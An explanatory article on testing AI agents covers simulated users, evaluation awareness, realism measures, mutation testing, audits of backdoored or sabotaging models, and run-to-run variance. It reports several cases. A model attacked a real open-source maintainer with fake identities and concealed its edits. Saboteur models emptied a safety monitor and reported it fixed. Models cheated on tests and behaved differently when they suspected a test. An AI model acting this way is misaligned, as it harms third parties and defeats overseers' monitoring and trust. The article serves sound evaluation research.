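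The simulator's mistakes did the most damage when it strayed from its goal, for example by stopping early or accepting an outcome its brief ruled out. The agent's pass rate was about 52 percentage points lower in conversations where this happened. A simulated customer may also give up early because the agent is serving it badly, so the simulator may not have caused all of that drop.

Simulator mistakes can also let an agent pass without doing all the work the test was meant to require. In 24.4% of the agent's successful conversations, the simulated customer had departed from its instructions in some way, most often by revealing information before the agent asked. One simulated phone company customer gave a name and number in its first message, so the agent never had to identify the caller. Mistakes like this barely changed the pass rate, but they made the test easier, and in successful conversations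 the agent made about one fewer tool call.

Developers should therefore check the simulated customer after passes as well as failures. If the shop looks for simulator mistakes only when its agent fails, it will remove the unfair failures but keep the undeserved passes, which will inflate the score.

A judge can do this checking, but it also makes mistakes. In the phone-company tasks, Jain and Sandhu compared the judge's verdicts with a log of what the simulated customers had done. The customer had skipped a required step in 54 conversations, and the judge found nothing wrong in 23 of them. It is better to check the simulator's actions with code wherever the harness records them.

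A simulator that follows its brief perfectly won't necessarily act like a person. People often misread their briefs, but a simulator that did the same would spoil a benchmark with one correct answer per task. An obedient simulator is therefore better for comparing two versions of an agent on fixed tasks, but the gym needs a lifelike one to forecast how the agent will do with real members.

### Agents that recognise a test

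Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. If a model behaves well only when it believes someone is checking, the test will make it look safer than it is. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may see no harm in hurting people it thinks are fictional.

Anthropic distinguishes clues in the environment from clues in the task. Implausible customers and contradictory tool results are clues in the environment, and testers can usually remove them without changing the purpose of the test. Clues in the task are much harder to remove. A test of what an agent does with evidence of fraud has to include that evidence, even though finding it during ordinary work is suspicious.

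Petri has both kinds, because its auditor invents most of what the model under test sees. Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added two measures against clues in the environment. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions before the model under test sees the result, and triggers a rewrite if something looks implausible. Anthropic also edited the seed instructions by hand, adding names, places and background so that the auditor had less to make up, and making the opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and having them come later.

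On Claude models, the edited seeds alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a model with an awareness score of 0.40 would still score about 0.21 after the median reduction from using both.

The scores count a model's awareness of being tested only when the model states it. Anthropic expected the changes to reduce unspoken awareness too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. This gap matters because Anthropic edited the scenarios until models mentioned tests less often, and some of the edits may have stopped models from mentioning a test without making them less suspicious.

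Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took less drastic action on their own initiative, but when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that the temptations had become so inconspicuous that some models missed or ignored them. A test can't show how a model would respond to evidence of fraud that it never noticed. Testers can partly correct for this by recording whether the model opened the relevant file and reporting results separately for the runs in which it did.

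The full release has 181 seeds, including 70 new ones that were not used in the comparison above. Two auditors ran every seed, producing 362 conversations per model, and three judges scored each conversation, for 1,086 scores per model. These are weaker evidence than 1,086 independent scores would be, because the judges all read the same conversations and the auditors worked from the same seeds, so each model faced only 181 different scenarios.

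### Measuring realism side by side

A model must be able to tell tests from real use to behave well only in tests. Researchers could therefore study test awareness by measuring how well models tell the two apart, without relying on models to mention that they think they are being tested.

Simply asking a model whether a transcript is a test works poorly. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently called real conversations tests. They therefore used a comparison called the realism win rate. A judge sees a test transcript beside a real one, knows that one of them is a test, and has to say which looks more realistic. The judge repeats this with the same test transcript and each of N real ones:

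realism win rate = (number of pairs in which the judge picks the test as the real one) / N

If the judge picks a test transcript over 5 of 25 real transcripts, its win rate is 20%. Averaging this rate over many test transcripts gives a win rate for the whole testing method.

If a method's test transcripts were indistinguishable from real ones, its win rate would average 50%, because a judge shown each pair in random order would favour the test half the time, whatever rule it used. A win rate well above 50% would also reveal the tests, because a judge could learn that the transcript that seems more realistic is usually the test.

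A win rate of 50% doesn't prove that the tests are indistinguishable from real use, since a judge that guessed at random would get the same result. Judges also differ a lot in how well they spot tests, as Kissane and colleagues found when they compared Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek V3.2. A low win rate is therefore strong evidence that a model could recognise the tests, but a high one shows only that this judge didn't.

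Kissane and colleagues used the measure on five coding scenarios in Petri. In each, a user asks the agent to fix a bug so that a failing test passes, without changing the test. The test has a requirement that no fix can meet, so the agent can make it pass only by cheating. When the researchers gave the auditor a library of real instructions, tools and code to copy or adapt, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

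The judge's reasoning described the test transcript as "too clean" much less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of than a small invented one.

The extra realism didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. One explanation is that this model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. But the judge could still pick out the test in about two thirds of the pairs, so the model may have recognised the improved tests as well. The experiment also had only 50 conversations for each setup, so a cheating rate near one half would have to change by about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant.

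### Which real transcripts?

The win rate depends heavily on which real transcripts the judge sees. Kissane and colleagues used two collections. The first held 25 of Kissane's own coding sessions. The second held ten coding sessions, ten harmful requests to chatbots and ten conversations with people in unusual or vulnerable situations.

A judge comparing a test transcript with an ordinary coding session can often identify the test by picking the more dramatic one. That rule fails when some of the real transcripts are dramatic too. Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another and found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake harmful requests from real people for tests. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias.

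The same thing would happen at the online shop. A furious customer demanding a split refund would look fake beside 25 questions about delivery dates but could look normal beside 25 real refund disputes, which are the fairer comparison. A shop about to launch its first agent won't have transcripts of an agent handling disputes, but it may have records of its human staff handling them.

Some scenarios look like tests even when their surroundings are realistic. In one, a coding agent learns that a newer model is about to replace it and has the chance to block its own shutdown. The story was the main sign that it was a test. Using real instructions, tools and code left the win rate against the mixed collection near 0%, while a more detailed and believable version of the story raised it to 15.0%. Adding the real material to that version raised it to 19.3%.

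Real material also did little to make tests of ordinary chat more realistic. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of real users' messages as inspiration, but the messages it wrote did not become substantially more convincing. For the gym and the shop, whose tests are mostly conversation, the simulated person is probably the hardest part to make realistic.

### Letting the model criticise its own test

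Critique refinement, a method from 2026, uses the model under test to make the auditor's actions more realistic. The auditor drafts its next action and asks the model what looks unrealistic about it. After the auditor revises the draft, the model compares the new version with the best one so far and picks the more realistic. Several drafts can be refined separately in parallel, with a knockout tournament to choose among the best version of each. Only the final choice goes into the test.

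With four parallel lines of two rounds each, the realism win rate tripled for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the models voiced suspicion of being tested about half as often. A companion method for coding agents, DISH (Deployment Imitating SWE-agent Harness), runs the model in software that programmers use, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. The instructions, tools and automatic reminders are real, but the auditor still writes the user's messages and the results of tool calls. DISH raised the win rate for all five models tested, and combining the two methods worked best for each.

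The win rate still never reached 50%. The evidence for critique refinement is also somewhat circular, because the model that picked the most realistic drafts also judged the finished transcripts. In early experiments, the developers found improvements with other judges too, so the gain is probably not just an artefact of using one judge. A future model could withhold its best clues so that it could keep recognising tests, and the method has no defence against that.

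More realistic tests didn't change behaviour in a consistent direction. With critique refinement, concerning behaviour rose slightly in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. Critique refinement also made the pressure in the tests more gradual and less obvious. The developers suspect that this made the Claude models more likely to give in, and made the scenarios for GPT-5.5 less harmful. The rise in the Claude models may therefore not mean that they had behaved better in the earlier tests because they recognised them as tests.

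To find out how much awareness matters, researchers would need pairs of tests that apply the same pressure and differ only in their clues. DISH comes closer to this, since it mainly changes the surroundings. Concerning behaviour stayed about the same under DISH, but spoken awareness did too, so the result doesn't settle the question.

Critique refinement uses a lot of computing power, which a tester could use for more attempts instead. The developers tried this by letting the auditor roll conversations back and raising its limit from 30 turns to 235, enough for eight or nine attempts per test. The worst attempt was more concerning than what critique refinement found, partly because the worst of several attempts usually looks worse than a single one. The tests were also less realistic. More attempts are still probably the better use of computing power for finding faults, but realism matters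 more for learning how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

### What a live environment can cost

Testers can avoid many of these clues by connecting the agent to the real world. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models open internet access in its cybersecurity tests, partly so they could download tools and partly to match what a skilled human attacker could do. It also had the developers' safety filters switched off, to measure the most the models could do.

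In July 2026, UK AISI ran a challenge in which models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, a model went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

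In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

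The design of the test made this more likely. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the model to believe it could solve the challenge only by going outside the simulated network. Nobody had told it to leave real people alone, either. These flaws don't excuse the behaviour, because in other runs the model had everything it needed and still went outside the network.

It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the challenge in a simulation. As in the original incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the test. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

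Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This rule seems right to me, because a model that can convince itself that real people are fake could do so in real use. The replays aren't conclusive, however. The people in them were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct, even though it argued for it badly.

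Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognized the test. Repeating the challenge on the open internet might help settle this, but it would put real people at risk again.

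Agents can also get live access by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Because of those instructions, they had much better reason than Mythos 5 to think that the systems were simulated.

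Finding out how far the problem went meant searching a lot of transcripts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 and found three of the four cases, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. UK AISI has reviewed around 40,000 of its own transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

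UK AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding finer network controls, checks that each task can be solved within its intended limits, and monitoring that can block an action during the test.

An online shop can get much of the realism with far less risk. It can run the agent in its real refund software on a copy of the order database, send payments to a test account, and deliver emails only to addresses it owns. The agent may still notice something odd, for instance if every customer's email address has the same domain, so the shop should vary such details.

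## How can a test be checked when nobody knows the right score?

Suppose the online shop's agent passes 90% of its test. The shop can use account records and human labels to check whether the agent handled a single conversation correctly, but no record contains the agent's true score. The shop can still create cases where it knows in advance what result the test should give, either by deliberately breaking the agent or by testing an agent that can't do the job.

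### Breaking a program on purpose

Programmers have long checked their tests this way. In mutation testing, they make a small change to a working program, such as changing a payment limit from "at most $100" to "less than $100", and run the existing tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. A test that fails has "killed" the mutant. If all the tests still pass, they have a gap, which here means that none of them tries a payment of exactly $100. *Test vs Mutant* (2026), a paper on generating software tests, explains that the mutation score is the share of mutants the tests kill. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could catch them, and programmers try to leave these "equivalent mutants" out of the score.

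Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) applied mutation testing to AI agents in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*. They trace the method to a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. They also cite a 2014 study by Just and colleagues, which looked at ordinary software rather than AI agents, as evidence that the mutation score is a useful guide to how well tests find real faults.

### Ten broken refund agents

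Suppose the shop has repaired its refund tool, which now adds up the payments on each order. It makes ten copies of the repaired agent and breaks each one in a different way. Then it runs its usual test on all ten, and on ten unbroken copies as well, without telling the judge which are which. These are the results for the broken copies:

| Planted fault | Did the test report a failure? |
|---|---|
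| The agent skips the identity check | Yes |
| The limit is $1,000 instead of $100 | Yes |
| The refund tool no longer adds up payments on an order | Yes |
| The agent refunds to any card the customer names | No |
| Customers can return goods for 90 days instead of 30 | Yes |
| Clearance items are refundable | No |
| The email tool reports success but sends nothing | No |
| The agent promises the money today instead of within five days | Yes |
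| The agent refuses large refunds instead of passing them to a colleague | Yes |
| The rule against discussing other customers' orders is missing | Yes, for a curt reply |

The test reported a failure in seven copies, but the last one shouldn't count. The judge failed it for a curt reply, which had nothing to do with the missing rule. When staff tried to get that copy to talk about other customers' orders, it refused every time, because the underlying model refuses even without the rule. As far as the staff can tell, removing the rule didn't change the copy's behavior, which makes it an equivalent mutant. Without that copy, the test caught six of nine real faults, or 67%.

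The test also reported failures in two of the ten unbroken copies, a false alarm rate of 20%. The shop needs both figures because a test that failed every agent would catch all nine faults.

Both figures are rough. Even if the nine faults were a random sample of agents' faults, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 30% to 93%. The interval for the false alarm rate would run from about 3% to 56%.

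The individual misses are more useful than the score. No simulated customer asked for the money on a different card or tried to return a clearance item, so the shop needs to add a scenario for each. More scenarios wouldn't expose the missing email, because the email tool reported success and the judge had only the transcript. The shop needs to check the outbox to catch that fault.

Exact copies are also a fairly easy check for false alarms. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents after each change, describes planting faults in an agent's prompt, tools, model and context. Some of its prompt changes should be harmless, such as swapping a word for a synonym, while others remove an instruction. A good test should detect the missing instruction without raising a false alarm over the synonym.

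### What a thousand planted faults showed

Kahani and Bagherzadeh planted faults in ten workflows, each a group of agents that pass work to one another. In one workflow, the first agent sends customers either to an agent that answers common questions or to one that books seats. The question-answering agent must not change anyone's seat. A planted fault might cut the link to one of these two agents, or let the question-answering agent change seats.

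The experiment used 14 kinds of change to make 1,084 mutants and took 29,601 agent runs. Because agents vary from run to run, a fault counted as caught only if at least two of three runs differed from the original's usual behaviour.

They then compared three small sets of tests meant to imitate common practice. The best set, modelled on a developer's quick checks, caught 72% of the faults that changed which agents or tools the workflow used, but only 56% of those that led to a forbidden tool call. A set modelled on benchmarks that check whether the agent completed its task caught 56% and 50%, respectively. An agent that can do something it shouldn't can usually still serve the customer, so a test that checks only whether the customer was served will often miss the fault.

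A fourth set, which had a test for every part of each workflow, caught every fault. This result was guaranteed because the researchers counted only the faults that at least one of those tests could catch.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh call the removal of a restriction the hardest fault to detect, with catch rates of 19% to 28%. But by their definition, the agent still can't use the tool after this change, so missing it may do little harm. The 56% figure matters more because it covers faults that gave the agent access to a forbidden tool.

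The paper's definition of a catch is also generous, because it requires only that the behaviour changed, whereas the shop's judge has to recognise that the new behaviour is wrong. The paper doesn't report how often an unchanged workflow would count as faulty under the same rule, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the catch rates.

### Hidden behaviours planted in models

Those faults were in the agents' instructions, tools and connections. Researchers plant faults in the model itself by training it to misbehave in a particular way. Anthropic tested three auditing agents on such models in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

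The first agent investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Working alone, the agent found the goal 13% of the time, and it often failed because it got stuck on an early idea. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

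Anthropic described the 88% as the share of tests that "measure what they're supposed to". The experiment supports a weaker claim, since a test could also distinguish the two models by a side effect of the training.

Agents have a big practical advantage over people as auditors here because Anthropic can start any number of identical agents from the same point, give half of them an extra tool, and measure whether the tool helps. A person who has found the hidden goal once can't search for it again without already knowing the answer.

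In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. One model gave glowing feedback to anyone who seemed to work at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent identified the hidden behaviour about 37% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tools, which had a second model generate many varied prompts, raised this above 50%.

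These figures are somewhat generous, because the agent could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark also can't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

The catch rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents describing it were much easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations, even when the behaviour was the same. The 37% therefore partly reflects the training methods. It isn't clear which method, if either, resembles how bad behaviour arises by accident.

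### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's whole pre-release model audit, including the person who reads the results. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The saboteurs were "overt", meaning the researchers hadn't trained them to make their sabotage hard to detect. Two benign models served as controls.

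Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to work out which of five models were saboteurs. Bowman classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models.

The auditing agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three. It had flagged damning transcripts from the other two, but these had little effect on the averages when it combined thousands of results. Twenty such transcripts out of 2,100 would raise an average by less than 0.1 points, even if each scored nine points above the rest. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning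 signs and reported that the service was fixed.

Both benign models used as controls misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs' scores stand out less. Compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out even without human review.

Results from five models show very little about how often the audit works. A method that catches only two-thirds of saboteurs would still catch all three in 30% of such experiments, and a method that accuses half of all benign models would clear both in 25%. All five also came from the same base model, and one person judged them all.

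The five identifications are more certain than this arithmetic suggests, because Bowman found transcripts of actual sabotage by each saboteur. It is less certain that an audit would catch other saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, and a saboteur that recognised the audit could behave well throughout.

### Agents that ought to fail

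It takes some effort to plant a fault. A cheaper check is to run an agent that can't possibly deserve to pass.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o had scored about 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse them. For these tasks, τ-bench mainly checked that the database was unchanged, so doing nothing counted as a correct refusal. On the retail tasks, which include fewer impossible requests, the same agent scored 6%. An agent that replied with the entire database scored slightly higher, with 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because some tasks required only that the right text appear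 somewhere in the reply.

The shop's test could easily have the same gap. If a third of its simulated customers ask for refunds that the policy forbids, and the test checks only that those customers received no money, an agent that never answers will score 33%.

Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The first part covers task validity, meaning that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second covers outcome validity, meaning that a pass shows the agent completed the task. The third covers how developers report their results. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and reporting in all ten.

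The checklist recommends that developers publish the scores of trivial agents, which can reveal undeserved passes. It also recommends an "oracle solver", a program that carries out a correct solution and should therefore pass, so that developers can spot unfair failures. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. An oracle solver would have started to fail those tasks, which would have alerted the developers.

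Checking that the do-nothing agent scores zero rules out only the crudest errors. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated auditor that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

Some errors are in the simulated tools themselves. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares the stated behavior of such tools with what their code does. In MedAgentBench, a benchmark built around simulated medical records, an agent that tries to change a record receives a message that the change succeeded, but no record changes. The benchmark's developers documented this simplification in their paper, but the agent is not told. The grader also relies on the message, so it can check only whether the agent sent the right request. Running the benchmark again won't reveal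 the problem, because it occurs every time.

They also found a tool in τ²-bench that adds data to a phone line without checking that the line is active, although its description includes this check. To test whether the scoring would detect the fault, they altered the reference solutions of 1,120 tasks so that each one added data to a suspended line. All 1,120 received full marks. After the researchers repaired the tool so that it rejected these requests, all 1,120 failed. The experiment shows that the scoring can reward this fault, but not that the fault has affected any published score, because none of the original reference solutions triggers it.

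### Testing a model that writes tests

In the cases above, people had built the test and wanted to know whether it worked. A team at Amazon's cloud division asked the same question about tests that a model writes from scratch.

Zhou, Woo and colleagues built EvalAgent, a coding assistant with extra instructions and templates for testing agents (*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, 2026). It reads an agent's code and the records of its earlier runs, decides what to measure, writes the code to measure it and produces a report. To compare it with other methods, they assembled AgentEvalBench, a collection of 20 agents, each with five test scenarios and two requests, one general and one specific. Each request counts as one case, for a total of 40.

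The main measure, Eval@1, is the share of cases in which the evaluation code runs without errors and gives a meaningful result on the first attempt. An evaluation that runs without errors still fails if it gives every agent a zero, uses invented data instead of the agent's real behaviour, or treats the agent's own answers as the correct ones.

EvalAgent reached 65%, or 26 of the 40 cases. The paper's abstract describes this as an improvement from 17.5%, the score of a method that writes the whole evaluation in a single prompt. But an ordinary coding assistant that read only the agent's source code reached 60%, or 24 cases. The researchers explain that some of the assistant's evaluations ran on stand-ins for the agent. Their definition of Eval@1 should have excluded those, so either EvalAgent's lead is larger than two cases or Eval@1 is hard to apply consistently.

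A meaningful result can also be wrong. One generated evaluation scored travel plans by counting uses of 30 verbs, so "the museum was closed" got the same score as a detailed plan for a visit. Its scores could still vary from plan to plan, so it might pass Eval@1.

To judge quality, the researchers used a second agent, the meta-evaluator, which inspects two evaluations of the same agent and compares them on five points:

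| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| Which evaluation measures more relevant things? | 30% |
| Which has better code? | 25% |
| Which meets the user's request better? | 15% |
| Which has the better plan? | 15% |
| Which follows its plan more closely? | 15% |

An evaluation gets the full weight for each point it wins and half for a tie. If it wins on relevance and code, ties on the user's request and loses on both questions about the plan, it gets 30 + 25 + 7.5 = 62.5 and beats its rival's 37.5.

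The meta-evaluator picked the same overall winner as the majority of three human experts in 39 of 40 cases. It agreed with them only 75% of the time on individual points, and only half the time on plan quality. The experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of their judgments, so a program that always answered "EvalAgent" would probably have agreed with them on individual points more often than the meta-evaluator did. The experts' preference for EvalAgent also makes the 39 out of 40 less impressive.

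Zhou, Woo and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because they had no right answers to check the evaluations against. But the better of two evaluations may still be bad, and none of the five points covers whether an evaluation can separate good agents from bad ones. The researchers could test this by planting a known fault in each of the 20 agents, running the generated evaluations again, and seeing whether the scores fall.

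### Does every judge need another judge?

The meta-evaluator is a judge of tests, and the three experts were there to judge the meta-evaluator. One could reasonably ask who judges the experts. Spelled out, this worry is an argument with four steps:

1. Nobody should rely on a judge without evidence that it is accurate.
2. Such evidence comes from comparing the judge's verdicts with verdicts from another source.
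3. The other source is also a judge, either a model or a person.
4. So nobody should rely on that source without evidence that it is accurate, which has to come from yet another judge.

If each judge must be checked by another, the chain of judges either never ends, returns to a judge already used, or stops at one that nobody has checked. By this argument, we never have a good reason to rely on the first judge.

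*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used two model judges to review 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, to separate real failures from broken tasks and grading errors. When the judges disagree with a benchmark, someone still has to decide whether the judges or the benchmark is right.

But the third step is often false. The shop deleted the rule about cards from one of its copies, so it doesn't need anyone's opinion to know that the rule is missing. Nobody has to judge whether the do-nothing agent served its customers. The chain ends wherever a check rests on something people know without relying on a judge. *TestJack* (2026) gets closer to such a check than a second opinion would. Its auditing agent looks for faults in code that has already passed a benchmark and writes tests to demonstrate them. Anyone can run those tests and see whether the code fails, although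 someone may still have to decide whether the tests check for the right behavior.

A defender of the argument could correctly reply that the shop still relies on something, such as having edited the right copy. But the shop can check this by opening a file, and mixing up files is unrelated to the mistakes a judge makes when reading a transcript. The argument's first step is plausible if it requires good evidence, but if it requires certainty, it would rule out thermometers too.

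A bigger problem in practice is that tests meant to work without a judge tend to end up using one. In *AuditBench*, a model judges whether any of the auditing agent's ten guesses matches the planted behaviour. This is much easier than finding the behaviour, but the model can still get it wrong.

Planted faults can also leave clues. If the shop breaks its agents mostly by deleting rules, the broken copies will have shorter instructions, and a tester might score well just by failing any agent with short instructions. In *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods of catching agent failures, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a score means little until the benchmark's makers have published how they produced the right answers and tested that process for shortcuts.

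### Faults nobody thought to plant

This reply to the argument covers only the faults on the shop's list. Whoever wrote the list probably wrote the scenarios too, so both will leave out anything they didn't think of. Suppose the agent refunds anyone who threatens to post a bad review. The shop didn't plant that fault, and none of its simulated customers makes threats, so the test could catch all nine planted faults and still miss this one.

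The 2014 study gives some reason to hope that tests that are good at finding planted faults are also good at finding other faults. But the planting method had a large effect in *AuditBench*, so this may not hold for agents.

Software can make the list depend less on anyone's imagination. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's software applied each kind of change wherever it fitted, so it broke connections a person might not have thought to break. It still used only the 14 kinds of change the researchers had defined.

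*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a more adversarial method, in which a model reads a program's tests and writes a fault designed to go undetected. A larger set of tests then checks whether the result is really a fault. The shop could likewise show a model its scenarios and ask for a broken agent that would pass them. It has no larger set of tests, so it would have to confirm each fault by hand.

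The shop can also check whether its test finds faults that nobody planted. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried this with their checker for simulated tools. They chose twelve tools before auditing any of them, and knew of no faults in eleven. The checker found that one tool was supposed to remove cancelled events from a calendar, but the events still appeared in searches. Reading the code confirmed the fault. When the researchers planted defects, the checker missed most of them, usually because none of its trial calls triggered the defect.

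People can confirm a fault like the one in the calendar once someone has found it, but they can't count the faults that remain. A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a rough figure. Suppose two testers work separately on the shop's agent. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 faults are on both lists. The second tester found half of the faults the first one found, so perhaps it finds about half of all faults, which would make the total 10 / 0.5, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain to be found.

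This estimate assumes that the two testers find faults independently. Two testers that run on the same model will probably notice the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If both always overlook the threat of a bad review, the estimate doesn't include that fault. When a real customer finds such a fault, the shop should add it to the list and plant it in every later check of the test.

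## Why does the same test give different scores when it is run again?

Suppose the shop adds scenarios for the faults its test missed, bringing the total to 50, and its agent passes 36 of the 50 (72%). The next day the agent passes 33 (66%), although nobody has changed the agent or the test. Seven scenarios have gone from pass to fail and four from fail to pass.

### Where the variation comes from

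Much of the variation comes from the agent under test. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one partly at random. Each pick affects the ones that follow, so a small difference can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which the same agent had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

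The tester's behavior also varies between runs. A simulated customer may suggest splitting the refund in one run and give up in the next, and a tester that writes new scenarios every time doesn't repeat the same test. Some of this variation is the tester's error. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents with a simulated caller and had to regenerate 12% of the conversations they checked, almost always because the caller had strayed from its instructions.

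Judges can also change their verdicts. Scale AI, a company that helps businesses build and evaluate agents, found that the results of one judge-based test could vary by 10% to 15% from one day to the next.

Scores also depend on the computers that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares the same Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different allowances of memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped any task that exceeded its allowance, even for a moment, and infrastructure errors spoiled 5.8% of the tasks. Without limits, the errors fell to 0.5% and the score rose by 6 percentage points. Some of the gain came from the agent being able to try methods that need more resources, such as installing a large set of data-science packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.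 Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, but it hasn't measured the effect. A server that is always too small lowers the score in every run, so repeating the test on it won't reveal the problem.

The last source of variation is the selection of tasks. Another 50 scenarios of the same kind would have given a different score. This can't explain the shop's drop from 72% to 66%, though, because the agent faced the same 50 scenarios on both days.

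### Why temperature zero doesn't remove it

Developers can set a model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most probable token, so it should give the same answer to the same request.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

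The cause is that computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. How busy the server is can therefore change which of two almost equally probable tokens gets the higher probability. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds without the fix. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also change a model's answers, especially in models that reason at length.

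Most developers rent their models and can't control any of this. Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well the agent works. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero, with the same software around it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a statistical reason not to change the temperature. If a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, then at temperature zero it always gets the questions above 0.5 right and the others wrong. The average score stays at 50% and the variation between runs disappears, but the variation between questions triples. If the model answers each question once, this increase exactly cancels the gain. Repeated runs can reduce the error at the original temperature, but not at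 temperature zero.

### How far off is the score?

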